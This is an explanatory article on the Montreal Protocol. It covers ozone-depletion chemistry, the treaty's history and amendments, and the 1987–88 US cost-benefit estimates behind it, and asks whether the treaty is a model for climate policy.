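# The Montreal Protocol as a Template for Climate Policy, and the Dispute over Its Costs

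## What did the Montreal Protocol require, and why is it called a template for climate policy?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that restricts the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres above the ground. Every country has since ratified it. IISD, a think tank that follows environmental negotiations, repeats a common description of it as "the most effective environmental treaty in history". The treaty keeps coming up in arguments about climate change because governments signed it before anyone could say precisely what compliance would cost.

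### The chemicals and what they do

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. In the stratosphere, it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops and marine life. Ozone-depleting substances release chlorine or bromine in the stratosphere. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry introduced around 1930 as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants. By the 1970s, manufacturers were also using them as propellants in spray cans, to blow plastic foam and to clean electronic parts. Halons, a related family that contains bromine, were used in fire extinguishers, especially for aircraft and computer rooms, where water or foam would ruin the equipment.

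CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, and rain does not wash them out. They drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine atom (Cl) then takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃) and passes it on to a free oxygen atom (O):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the two steps turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules (O₂) and leave the chlorine atom unchanged, which makes chlorine a catalyst. One chlorine atom can repeat the cycle thousands of times before another reaction locks it into a stable compound, so small amounts of CFC destroy a great deal of ozone. Bromine destroys even more ozone per atom than chlorine does.

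The process runs differently and faster over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex encloses air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert the stable chlorine compounds back into forms that destroy ozone once sunlight returns in spring. This seasonal loss is the ozone hole.

The harm is slow to reverse because the gases last a long time. CFC-12, once the standard refrigerant in cars and household refrigerators, has an atmospheric lifetime of about a century, and CFC-11, much used in foams, about half that. If all emissions of CFC-12 stopped today, about 61% of what is now in the air would remain in 50 years and about 37% in a century. If emissions were only held constant, the concentration would keep rising for decades, as each year's release added to what was left from earlier years.

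### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* arguing that CFCs would carry chlorine to the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. They based this prediction on laboratory chemistry, and no one had yet observed any ozone loss. The United States still banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps. World production fell for a while, then grew again in the 1980s as other uses expanded.

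Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985. It recognised ozone depletion as a global problem (World Meteorological Organization [WMO], 2025). The parties promised to cooperate on research and exchange information, and set up a procedure for adopting later protocols, but did not agree to limit any chemical.

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted so large a loss. The discovery made the talks more urgent, though scientists still disagreed about the cause of the loss when negotiators met in Montreal, and some suspected changes in the winds. The treaty was signed on 16 September 1987, according to the conference's closing record, the Ozone Secretariat's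 *Montreal Protocol Final Act* (1987), and entered into force on 1 January 1989.

### What governments agreed to in 1987

The 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol* covered five CFCs and three halons. It limited both production and consumption, and defined consumption as "production plus imports minus exports". A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 therefore consumes 90, whether or not anyone has yet released the gas. The limits applied to the CFCs as one group and the halons as another, with each chemical weighted by its power to destroy ozone. CFC-113, a solvent, had a weight of 0.8, so ten tonnes of it counted as eight tonnes of CFC-11. A government could keep the uses it valued most and cut others, as long as each group's weighted total stayed within its limit.

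For CFCs the ceilings on consumption were these:

- from 1 July 1989, the level of 1986;
- from 1 July 1993, 80% of that level;
- from 1 July 1998, 50% of that level.

For halons, the protocol required only a freeze at the 1986 level, from the start of 1992. Production could somewhat exceed the ceilings. At the 80% stage, for example, the protocol allowed an extra 10% of 1986 output to supply developing countries and to let plants in different countries consolidate (FCDO, 1990).

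Developing countries whose annual consumption was below 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each step by ten years. They are called Article 5 countries, after the article of the treaty that lists their rights.

The second CFC cut was the contested one. A negotiating draft kept by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, leaves its date undecided, with eight and ten years after entry into force both in brackets. In both the draft and the final text, the cut takes effect unless a large majority votes to stop it, so governments that came to regret the target would have to assemble that majority.

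A 50% cut would have slowed the build-up of chlorine without ending it. The parties turned the cut into a phase-out through adjustments and amendments. An adjustment tightens the limits on a chemical already in the treaty, and a sufficient majority can impose it on all parties without fresh ratification. An amendment adds chemicals or institutions and binds only the countries that ratify it. In the adjusted text reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission, a US agency, the 50% ceiling begins on 1 January 1995, three and a half years earlier than first agreed. The table gives the successive schedules for the original CFCs in countries outside Article 5.

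| Ceiling on CFC consumption (share of 1986) | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | July 1993 | – | – |
| 50% | July 1998 | January 1995 | – |
| 25% | – | – | January 1994 |
| 15% | – | January 1997 | – |
| Zero | – | January 2000 | January 1996 |

Article 5 countries had until 2010 to reach zero. The London amendment of 1990 also added two chlorinated solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, and created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay for developing countries' compliance. The Copenhagen amendment of 1992 added the fumigant methyl bromide and the HCFCs, weaker ozone-depleting substances that industry had adopted as temporary replacements for CFCs. Amendments agreed in Montreal in 1997 and Beijing in 1999 required licences for trade in the controlled chemicals and limited HCFC production. The Kigali Amendment of 2016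 extended the treaty to HFCs, later substitutes that do not deplete ozone but warm the climate.

### The ozone layer now

The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat in November 2026. The substances already in the atmosphere are disappearing more slowly because they are long-lived. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their amount in the Antarctic stratosphere has declined by about a third relative to pre-hole levels since peaking around 2000. It also cites the official 2022 assessment, which found that if policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 values by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

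The executive summary of the next official assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page.

The size of the ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to progress because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributed this to an unusually powerful polar vortex and still expects recovery later this century. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole could have been one to two million square miles (roughly 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak.

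The treaty's limits do not count feedstocks, which are controlled chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, and some of that material leaks. According to new research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), rising feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

### What climate negotiators borrowed

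The climate treaties followed the same sequence as the ozone treaties. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, like the Vienna Convention, set a general aim and a procedure but no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then gave industrial countries numerical targets, measured against a base year and applied to a weighted basket of gases. This sequence is attractive because governments can join the first treaty without committing to cuts, while the science and the costs are still in dispute, and negotiate targets later within an existing institution.

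Climate policy also borrowed the Montreal Protocol's regular expert review, at least in part. The protocol requires its parties to reassess the controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990, based on scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) calls the scientific assessments "direct scientific input" to that process. WMO and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and its reports also go to negotiators. However, these reports do not lead to a vote on tighter limits, because the climate parties have never agreed on voting rules for such decisions and so proceed by consensus. They therefore have nothing like the adjustments made in London and Copenhagen.

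Climate treaties also followed the Montreal Protocol in treating developing countries differently, but they changed the terms. The Protocol gave those countries the same obligations with a ten-year delay, while Kyoto gave them no numerical targets. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead asks every government to set its own target and renew it every five years. No climate treaty has adopted the Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries that don't join.

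### The terms of the cost argument

The dispute over whether the ozone case can guide climate policy depends largely on estimates of cost and benefit, which use a few technical terms. In a hypothetical example that illustrates all of these terms, a ban on a chemical costs firms $10 million today and, 30 years from now, lowers the risk of death for a million people by one in 100,000 each. On average, the ban would then prevent ten deaths, though no one could say whose.

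The value of a statistical life is the amount of money an analysis assigns to preventing one such expected death. If each of the million people would pay $30 for the reduction in risk, together they would pay $30 million to prevent ten deaths, so the value of a statistical life is $3 million. The figure describes what people will pay for small changes in risk, not the price of any particular person's life.

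The cost is paid now, but the $30 million benefit arrives in 30 years. To compare them, an analyst converts the benefit into its present value, the equivalent amount today. At 3% a year, $12.4 million invested now would grow to $30 million in 30 years, so the present value is $12.4 million.

The 3% is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the analysis reduces future sums. At 7%, the same benefit has a present value of only $3.9 million. The benefit-cost ratio, the present value of benefits divided by that of costs, is therefore 1.24 at 3% and 0.39 at 7%. The ban's benefits exceed its costs only at the lower rate, though the facts about the chemical are the same. The choice of rate matters a good deal for ozone and climate policy, where most of the costs come early and the benefits spread over a century or more.

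The $10 million was an ex ante estimate, made before the rule took effect. Suppose an auditor concludes ten years later that firms spent only $6 million. That is an ex post estimate, and at a 3% discount rate it raises the ratio to about 2.1. It is still an estimate, because the auditor has to judge what firms would have spent without the ban. That scenario without the ban is the baseline. If firms were about to abandon the chemical anyway, the ban cost them less than their accounts suggest, and it also achieved less. Newman's estimate for the 2026 ozone hole also uses a baseline, the chlorine levels of 2000.

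The break-even cost is the cost at which a policy's net benefit falls to zero, here $12.4 million at a 3% rate. An analyst who does not know the true cost can still ask whether it is likely to exceed that figure. The marginal abatement cost is the cost of cutting one more unit. If eliminating 100 tonnes costs $1 million and eliminating 101 costs $1.05 million, the last tonne costs $50,000. The marginal cost usually rises as cuts get deeper, because firms give up the easiest uses first.

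### Two opposed lessons

Those who see the Protocol as a template argue that governments acted on a serious risk without waiting for exact cost figures, began with a modest cut, and tightened it as substitutes appeared and knowledge improved. They say governments should not need a precise cost estimate before acting on greenhouse gases, because the most successful environmental treaty never had one and the cost depends partly on whether governments act.

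Critics of the analogy argue that the ozone decision was easy in ways that a climate decision is not. A small number of companies made CFCs, for a limited set of uses, while fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy. The critics also hold that the benefits of protecting the ozone layer exceeded the costs many times over, so even a rough estimate may have been good enough, but that no one can assume the same of deep cuts in carbon dioxide.

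## What cost figures existed when governments decided?

Governments had cost estimates when they signed the Montreal Protocol. The best documented are American, because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began paying for studies of CFC controls soon after the aerosol ban of 1978 and the White House papers from the spring of 1987 are now public. These estimates cover only costs to the United States, and they differ by large factors even for the same cut.

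### Early estimates from RAND

The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, did much of the early work, estimating for EPA the cost of controlling the CFC uses that remained after the aerosol ban. Rabin's *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* summarised RAND's first results in the spring of 1981. RAND had found no technical fix for some of the most important uses, including car air conditioners and building insulation. RAND also found that mandatory equipment standards would slow the growth of emissions without stopping it, and would cost about twice as much as tradable permits that achieved the same reduction. Under a permit system, firms that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to other firms, so the regulator does not need to know which firms can cut cheaply.

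EPA proposed in October 1980 to freeze production, and RAND also estimated the cost of doing so. Palmer and Quinn (1981), in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, calculated that holding US production at its 1980 level would cost the economy between $275 million and $342 million by 1990. The lower figure applied if firms and consumers adopted CFC-saving methods early in the decade, and the higher one if they adjusted slowly to rising prices. Palmer and Quinn also expected the cap to shift up to twelve times that cost from CFC users and their customers to other parts of the economy. They thought some foam packaging makers might close, laying off up to 2,000 workers.

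RAND kept adding to this work. *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions* (Mooz, Dole and colleagues, 1982) examined about 100 ways to reduce emissions and identified nine that the United States could adopt without serious economic effects. *Social Cost of Technical Control Options to Reduce Emissions of Potential Ozone Depleters* (Camm, Quinn and colleagues, 1986) updated the earlier figures with new prices and new information from industry. US officials therefore had several years of cost studies to draw on when talks on the protocol began in December 1986.

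### The estimates of May 1987

On 20 May 1987, President Reagan's Domestic Policy Council, a committee of cabinet members, met to review the US position in the talks. A negotiating draft from April called for a freeze at 1986 levels, an automatic 20% cut and a further 30% cut on terms still in dispute. Hill (1987), the head of the White House Council on Environmental Quality, opposed any change of position so late in the process in a memo written that day, *Discussion at today's Domestic Policy Council Meeting regarding Ozone*. The folder that holds the memo also contains a background paper and a set of economic talking points, from the files of Beryl Sprinkel, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers.

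According to the talking points, industry estimated that a US freeze on the three main CFCs would cost about $180 million a year in the mid-1990s. EPA expected a freeze followed by a 30% cut to cost three to four times as much. The talking points also say that cost estimates "cannot be precise before the fact", and a shorter version calls them "speculative".

In the memo *Ozone Background Paper*, Moore (1987), a member of the Council of Economic Advisers, started from the higher of EPA's figures and concluded that a freeze plus a 20% cut would cost no more than $13 billion in present value. He did not show the calculation or state the period it covered. He expected the true cost to be much lower if substitutes turned out cheaper than people then assumed, and he thought estimates would improve with experience.

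A third set of figures comes from testimony that Eileen Claussen, an EPA director, was preparing for the Senate. The draft, dated 8 May, is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Draft Ozone Issue Paper Outline* folder. The table shows all three sets.

| Who made the estimate | Policy | Period | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Freeze | to 2000 | about $1 billion |
| EPA, as cited by the White House | 30% cut | to 2000 | $3–4 billion |
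| EPA, draft testimony | Freeze on CFC-11 and CFC-12 only | 1985–2000 | about $200 million |
| EPA, draft testimony | 30% cut in CFC-11 and CFC-12 only | 1985–2000 | about $700 million |
| Moore | Freeze plus 20% cut | not stated | at most $13 billion |

The White House figures are about five times those in Claussen's draft. Part of the gap must arise because the draft totals leave out CFC-113 and the halons. The draft totals are also based on the assumption that every firm would take the cheapest available step, though Claussen warned that some would not and that EPA could not account for hidden costs. The two sets differ less in relative costs, with the 30% cut costing roughly three to four times as much as the freeze in both.

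### How far the cheap cuts would go

EPA's consultants had identified more than 600 ways to reduce the use of CFCs and halons across 81 applications, and the agency ranked the short-term ones by cost. According to the background paper filed with Hill's memo, measures costing less than $0.15 for each kilogram avoided could cut US use, weighted by ozone-depleting power, by 30%. Measures costing up to $2.30 a kilogram could cut it by a further 5%, and more expensive ones by another 16%. The paper gives a total of 61%, but these three figures add up to 51%, so at least one number is wrong.

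CFC-12 then sold for about 70 cents a pound, or $1.54 a kilogram, so the cheapest measures cost less than a tenth of the price of the chemical. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library draft lists some examples. Maintenance crews could recycle the refrigerant in large cooling units during servicing instead of letting it escape, as they usually did. Car makers could test air conditioners for leaks with a different gas, and food companies could switch from foam packaging to paper.

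As a rough calculation, suppose that demand for CFCs grew by 2.5% a year, the rate in EPA's no-controls scenario. By 1993 it would be 19% above the 1986 level. Saving 30% would bring use down to 83% of the 1986 level, just above the treaty's 80% ceiling, and the next 5% of savings would close the gap. By 1998 demand would be 34% above the 1986 level, and reaching the 50% ceiling would take a saving of about 63%, more than either total for the short-term measures. Known methods at known prices could therefore achieve the first cut, but the second depended on slower changes in equipment and on chemicals that no one was yet selling.

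### Substitutes without a price

For many of the largest uses, industry had no commercial substitute in 1987. The White House background paper estimated that substitutes would take at least five to ten years to reach the market, with ten more likely. The known methods of making the new compounds had low yields and produced large amounts of waste, some of it toxic. Toxicity tests would take three to four years, and manufacturers would probably not start them until they had chosen a production process. Customers might wait for the results before redesigning their products, and producers still had to build full-scale plants.

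DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, was more optimistic about timing. It expected to bring substitutes to market in five or six years, not counting the time customers would need to switch, and guessed that they would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. DuPont gave EPA's expert panel a range of $2 to $4 a pound for the refrigerant now called HFC-134a, compared with 70 cents for CFC-12. It gave a range of $1.25 to $2.50 for HCFC-123, a possible replacement for CFC-11 in foam, compared with 60 cents for CFC-11.

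These price ranges did not directly measure the cost to the economy. CFCs made up a very small part of the final price of most products. Representatives of the car and refrigeration industries told the panel they would prefer a substitute that needed few design changes, even at several times the price of CFCs. Makers of rigid foam insulation said they could not afford a large price increase. A compound's price range would also matter little if the compound failed its toxicity tests.

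Forecasters also disagreed about how a freeze would affect the price of CFCs. In one industry estimate, the real price would rise two to three times within three years and four times after seven. EPA replied that cheap conservation measures would hold the price down, so a freeze alone would not bring substitutes to market in the short term. It believed that would take a cut of 50% or more. If so, the measures that made the early cuts affordable would also weaken the incentive to develop new chemicals.

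Industry's best-documented public estimate of total costs came after the treaty. In December 1987, EPA proposed rules to carry out the Protocol. *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Kevin Fay of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group, praised EPA for keeping close to the treaty but predicted that the rules would double the price of CFCs and cost industry $5.5 billion by 2010. That is far more than the $1 billion in the White House papers, but Fay's figure was for a 50% cut over a longer period, while the earlier one was for a freeze. The two totals therefore give little support to the idea that industry told the public one thing and the government another.

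### How EPA built its 1988 estimate

The fullest cost estimate, EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), appeared almost eleven months after the Protocol was signed. US agencies have to prepare such an analysis, a formal study of costs and benefits, for each major rule. This one accompanied the final rule that carried out the Protocol in the United States. It replaced a December 1987 draft, after EPA had received 497 comments on its proposal.

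EPA built its cost figures from engineering studies. Its contractors divided CFC and halon use into 74 applications and listed nearly 900 possible responses. The agency discarded about 350 because of toxicity, technical problems or expense, and estimated costs for the other 550. It then dropped all but about 300 of these, for example where two chemicals could serve the same purpose and firms would realistically use only one.

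For each response, EPA estimated the first year firms could use it, how long it would take to spread through the industry, and how much CFC use it could eventually replace. It also calculated a trigger price, the increase in the price of CFCs at which the response would start to pay for itself. For example, if a recycling machine would save a garage 100 kilograms of refrigerant a year but cost $300 a year more than that refrigerant is worth at current prices, the trigger price would be $3 a kilogram, and the garage would buy the machine once CFC prices had risen by that much.

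The agency's model sorted the responses from cheapest to most expensive and added them in that order until they saved enough CFCs to meet the treaty's ceiling for that year. The trigger price of the last response needed became the forecast increase in the price of CFCs.

Only part of the extra money that users spend because of a limit on CFC supply is a cost to society. If the limit cuts the supply of a CFC from 100 kilograms to 80 and raises its price by $5 a kilogram, users pay $400 more for what they still buy. Producers receive that $400, so the country as a whole is no poorer. Economists call this a transfer payment. If doing without the other 20 kilograms takes $60 of extra labour, equipment and materials, that $60 is the social cost. EPA counted only social costs in its headline figures and reported transfers separately.

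The distinction helps explain why regulators and CFC users could give such different accounts of the same rule. Under EPA's slower scenario, the social cost through 2000 was $2.7 billion, and transfers came to another $7.3 billion. A firm that bought CFCs would bear its share of both. The transfers also worried some analysts EPA cited. The agency planned to give production quotas to existing producers, and the economist Stephen DeCanio warned that higher CFC prices would then reward those companies for delaying substitutes. He recommended a fee to take back part of the gain.

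### Slow and fast adoption

The largest uncertainty in the calculation was how quickly firms would change their practices, so EPA ran it under two sets of assumptions, Case 1 and Case 2. The dollar figures below are in 1985 prices, and the social costs are present values at a 2% discount rate.

| | Case 1: slow adoption | Case 2: fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Garages that recycle car refrigerant | large ones only | all sizes |
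| Blending dimethyl ether into CFC-12 for car air conditioners | not possible | replaces 20% of the CFC |
| Solvent use replaced by water- or terpene-based cleaning by 1998 | 24% | 50% |
| Remaining aerosol use replaced by 1998 | 50% | 100% |
| Rise in CFC price in 1989, per kilogram | $6.69 | none |
| Social cost of the Protocol to 2000 | $2.7 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Social cost of the Protocol to 2075 | $39.5 billion | $20.8 billion |

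Writers who cite EPA's estimate for the Protocol usually give $21 billion, the rounded Case 2 figure. EPA used it to compare costs and benefits in the executive summary, with a note that it assumes firms adopt controls "expeditiously". Under slow adoption the cost is nearly twice as high. EPA warned readers not to treat Case 1 as the most likely outcome, but it did not call Case 2 the most likely one either. The choice of case makes little difference to the comparison with benefits, which the next section covers, but it matters a great deal to anyone who compares $21 billion, as a forecast, with what the phase-out eventually cost.

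The two cases also produced the ranges in EPA's summary. A freeze on CFCs alone would cost $7 billion to $19 billion through 2075. The strictest option, in which the United States went on to cut its CFC use by 80% while other countries stopped at 50%, would cost $24 billion to $65 billion. In the detailed chapter on costs, the lower end of the second range is $32 billion, and EPA did not explain the difference.

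Costs through 2000 make up only about 5% of the Case 2 total and 7% of the Case 1 total. In Case 1, the annual cost rises from $47 million in 1989 to $707 million in 1998 and $1.9 billion in 2050, because EPA assumed that demand for CFCs would otherwise have kept growing until then. Most of the headline figure therefore depends on a guess about the mid-century market for refrigerants and foams. EPA thought its long-term cost estimates were probably too high, since no model could include technologies not yet invented.

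EPA also modeled a two-year delay in the arrival of the main substitutes. Under Case 1, the delay raised the cost through 2000 from $2.7 billion to $4.3 billion. In 1993, the measures available in the model were not enough to meet the 20% cut, and the price increase reached $50 a kilogram, the maximum the programmers had allowed. Under Case 2, in which firms were quick to recycle refrigerant and change their cleaning methods, the delay added only $20 million.

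### What "the costs were unknown" means

A freeze is the easiest policy to compare across these sources. For the years to 2000, EPA's 1988 estimates of its cost ranged from $50 million with fast adoption to $692 million with slow adoption, while industry estimated $1 billion. The highest estimate was twenty times the lowest, although they did not all cover the same chemicals. Even the highest averages less than $100 million a year, in an economy that produced more than $4 trillion a year. Officials could not tell which estimate was right, but they had good reason to think a freeze would be cheap.

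Governments knew much less about the cost of deeper cuts. EPA described its 1988 results as indications of the "potential order of magnitude" of costs. For some compounds, it could not say where as much as 20% of production went. Its estimates left out administrative costs, temporary unemployment and any harm from the substitutes themselves. A paper for a UN Environment Programme workshop (UNEP, 1986) had expressed a similar view before the negotiations began. It said that a regulator should in theory tighten controls until the cost just equals the benefit, but that with this much uncertainty it was "simply impracticable to be so precise".

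Governments therefore had cost estimates when they acted, but no reliable total for what they signed. None of the totals in the May 1987 papers covers the full 50% cut that negotiators adopted that September. EPA's strictest option in 1988 was an 80% cut, so its analysis did not cover the cost of the complete phase-out that the parties agreed on in London two years later.

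## How were the cuts justified without precise costs?

US officials justified the cuts by comparing a very large benefit with a cost that was small in every estimate they had. The Council of Economic Advisers made this argument in a single page four months before governments signed the treaty, and EPA made it at length in 1988. In both versions, almost all of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths in the United States. The justification therefore depended much less on the cost figures than on a forecast of deaths over the next 180 years and the value analysts placed on preventing them.

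### The memo of 15 May 1987

Moore wrote his memo to get a paragraph on costs and benefits into the background paper for the cabinet-level meeting of 20 May. He took his death counts from EPA's risk assessment, which covered people then alive and everyone born through 2075. He put a monetary value on the deaths "under standard assumptions" about the value of a statistical life and the discount rate, but didn't state those assumptions.

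| Step | US skin cancer deaths avoided | Benefit (1987 dollars) | Benefit per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze plus 20% cut | 992,900 | $1,328 billion | $1.34 million |
| Further 30% cut | 78,700 | $106 billion | $1.35 million |

The last column is not in the memo, but it helps check the $1,328 billion figure, whose first digits are blurred in the surviving copies. Moore applied the same assumptions to both steps, so the value per death should be about the same for each, as it is with $1,328 billion. A reading of $328 billion would give only $330,000 per death, a quarter of the figure for the further cut.

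Moore compared the $1,328 billion benefit with his cost ceiling of $13 billion and got a benefit-cost ratio of about 100 to 1. He called the benefit a lower bound because it left out non-fatal cancers, cataracts and everything unrelated to health. He gave no cost for the further 30% cut, but wrote that it appeared to be justified, at a much smaller ratio, and that better cost estimates would be available before it took effect. His own figures would have supported a stronger statement, that the further cut would pay for itself at any cost below $106 billion, eight times his ceiling for the freeze and the first cut together.

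Cabinet members received a vaguer version. The background paper sent out on 18 May, now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) folder, kept Moore's death counts but left out his table, cost ceiling and ratio. It put the benefits "on the order of hundreds of billions". The 100 to 1 ratio did reach the talking points in Sprinkel's file, though that doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

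### Why a rough cost could be enough

If officials know that a policy's benefit is at least *B* and its cost is at most *C*, and *B* is larger than *C*, the policy is worth adopting even if the exact figures are unknown. A study that narrowed the cost from "below $13 billion" to "$4.2 billion" would not change the decision, and waiting for it would let more chlorine build up in the stratosphere. With a benefit of $1,328 billion, the policy would have been worth adopting even if the true cost had been a hundred times Moore's ceiling.

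Some analysts think officials hardly needed numbers to justify the cuts. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) quotes the economist James Hammitt's judgment that, given the risk of a global catastrophe, "even a qualitative benefit-cost comparison was sufficient to support regulation".

This reasoning works for a choice between acting and doing nothing, but negotiators in 1987 had to choose among a freeze, a 20% cut, a 50% cut and something deeper. A high ratio of benefits to costs for a whole package does not show that its last part is worth having. For example, a policy that costs $10 billion and brings $1,000 billion in benefits has a ratio of 100 to 1. If $9 billion of the cost adds only the last $5 billion of the benefits, a smaller policy would be better. EPA's 1988 analysis is more useful than the memo here because it compared several depths of cut.

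### EPA's comparison of 1988

EPA estimated benefits and costs for seven policies, each measured against a baseline with no controls. The table gives the main results as present values in billions of 1985 dollars, using a 2% discount rate. The two cost columns use the fast and slow adoption scenarios described earlier.

| Policy | Benefits | Cost, fast adoption | Cost, slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
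| CFC freeze | 3,314 | 7 | 19 |
| 20% CFC cut | 3,396 | 12 | 27 |
| 50% CFC cut | 3,488 | 13 | 37 |
| 50% CFC cut and halon freeze (the Protocol) | 3,575 | 21 | 40 |
| The Protocol, with an 80% CFC cut in the US | 3,589 | 24 | 65 |
| The Protocol's limits, adopted by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 | 40 |

The Protocol would have broken even at a cost of $3,575 billion, not far short of US annual output at the time. That is about 170 times the estimated cost with fast adoption and 90 times the estimate with slow adoption, and it is hard to imagine the estimates being that far off.

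Deaths avoided account for $3,440 billion of the benefit, or 96%. Non-fatal skin cancers add $74 billion, valued at the cost of treatment, and cataracts add $3 billion. The remaining $58 billion covers crops, fish, plastics that deteriorate in sunlight, and harbours threatened by rising seas. EPA considered these estimates much less certain than those for health effects. For example, it had projected losses for the whole commercial fish catch from experiments on anchovy larvae. Still, the benefits other than avoided deaths come to $135 billion, more than three times the cost under slow adoption, so at a 2% discount rate the Protocol would have passed EPA's test even if the agency had given no value to preventing deaths.

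The comparison leaves out several benefits as well as the costs noted earlier. EPA put no price on the pain and suffering of skin cancer patients, damage to the immune system or most effects on wild plants and marine life.

The long delay between costs and benefits created an accounting problem. Money spent in 2050 might save someone born in 2080 from dying in 2150, so wherever the calculation stops, it will include some costs whose benefits come too late to count. EPA compared all costs up to 2075 with the benefits to people born before 2075, following those people until 2165. It separately estimated costs of $7 billion to $13 billion between 2076 and 2165, against $680 billion in health benefits for people born after 2075. Because these later benefits exceeded the later costs, EPA concluded that stopping the main comparison at 2075 did not make the treaty look better than it was.

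EPA included the case of the United States acting alone only for comparison, but it has attracted attention because the estimated benefits are 65 times the costs. Sunstein concludes that the country would have gained by adopting the controls even if no other country had. In EPA's projections, however, acting alone mostly postpones the damage. The world would have lost 27% of its ozone by 2075 instead of 50%, but the loss would still have reached 49% by 2100.

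### What each further cut added

The freeze alone accounts for $3,314 billion, or about 93%, of the Protocol's $3,575 billion benefit. In EPA's model, ozone loss in 2100 is at least 50% with no controls, 7.6% with a freeze, and 1.2% with the full Protocol. So most of the benefit comes from stopping growth in CFC use. The table below separates the steps, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| Step | Extra benefit | Extra cost, fast adoption | Extra cost, slow adoption |
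|---|---|---|---|
| From no controls to a CFC freeze | 3,314 | 7 | 19 |
| From a freeze to a 20% cut | 82 | 5 | 8 |
| From a 20% cut to a 50% cut | 92 | 1 | 10 |
| Adding the halon freeze | 87 | 8 | 3 |
| From 50% to 80% in the US only | 14 | 3 | 25 |

Every step up to and including the Protocol is worth far more than it costs in both scenarios. The cut from 20% to 50%, which negotiators fought over, returns at least nine times its cost. These ratios are still much lower than 170 to 1, and going on to an 80% cut would gain the United States $11 billion if industry adapted quickly but lose it $11 billion if industry adapted slowly. A better cost estimate would have been worth paying for at that point, though the ratio for the whole package was still at least 55 to 1.

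The lack of precise costs was harmless for the decision to freeze CFCs and probably harmless for the 50% cut, but not for one of the deeper cuts that EPA considered in 1988. This limits how far the ozone case supports the idea that governments can do without precise costs.

### Changing the assumptions

Using different assumptions, EPA recalculated its comparison of the Protocol with no controls. In these tests, it counted only avoided deaths as benefits and used the cost estimates for fast adoption. The ratios below come from EPA's rounded totals, except the one at a 6% discount rate, which EPA reported as about 12 to 1.

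| Assumption changed | Benefit ($ billion) | Cost ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,440 | 21 | 164 |
| Discount rate of 0% | 43,214 | 60 | 720 |
| Discount rate of 1% | 10,908 | 35 | 312 |
| Discount rate of 6% | 54 | 5 | 12 |
| Value of a statistical life of $2 million | 2,293 | 21 | 109 |
| Value of a statistical life of $12 million | 13,761 | 21 | 655 |
| Weaker link between radiation and cancer | 1,845 | 21 | 88 |
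| Ozone loss never exceeds 30% | 1,947 | 21 | 93 |
| Death rates from all causes after age 35 fall 75% by 2100 | 1,110 | 21 | 53 |
| Discount rate of 6% and a statistical life of $2 million | 36 | 5 | 7 |

The benefits exceed the costs in every row. EPA's main value of $3 million for a statistical life was not especially high, and the agency noted that some experts proposed much higher values for risks that people do not choose to take. The benefit also depended little on how many countries took part, falling only from $3,440 billion to $3,380 billion if no more developing countries joined.

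The weakness of the exercise is that EPA mostly changed one assumption at a time, combining only changes to the discount rate and the value of a statistical life. The least favourable combination gave a benefit-cost ratio of 7 to 1. Also assuming the weaker link between radiation and cancer would roughly halve that ratio, and slow adoption would at least halve it again, to 2 to 1 or less. That would still justify acting, but the size of the cost would matter much more.

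The same combination of a 6% discount rate and a $2 million value also changes the comparison between different cuts. A freeze brings $31 billion in benefits and costs $1.1 billion, but going from a 20% cut to a 50% cut adds about $2 billion in benefits and about $2 billion in costs. An official who accepted those assumptions would have had good reason to support the freeze and to ask for better cost figures before agreeing to the Protocol's 50% cut.

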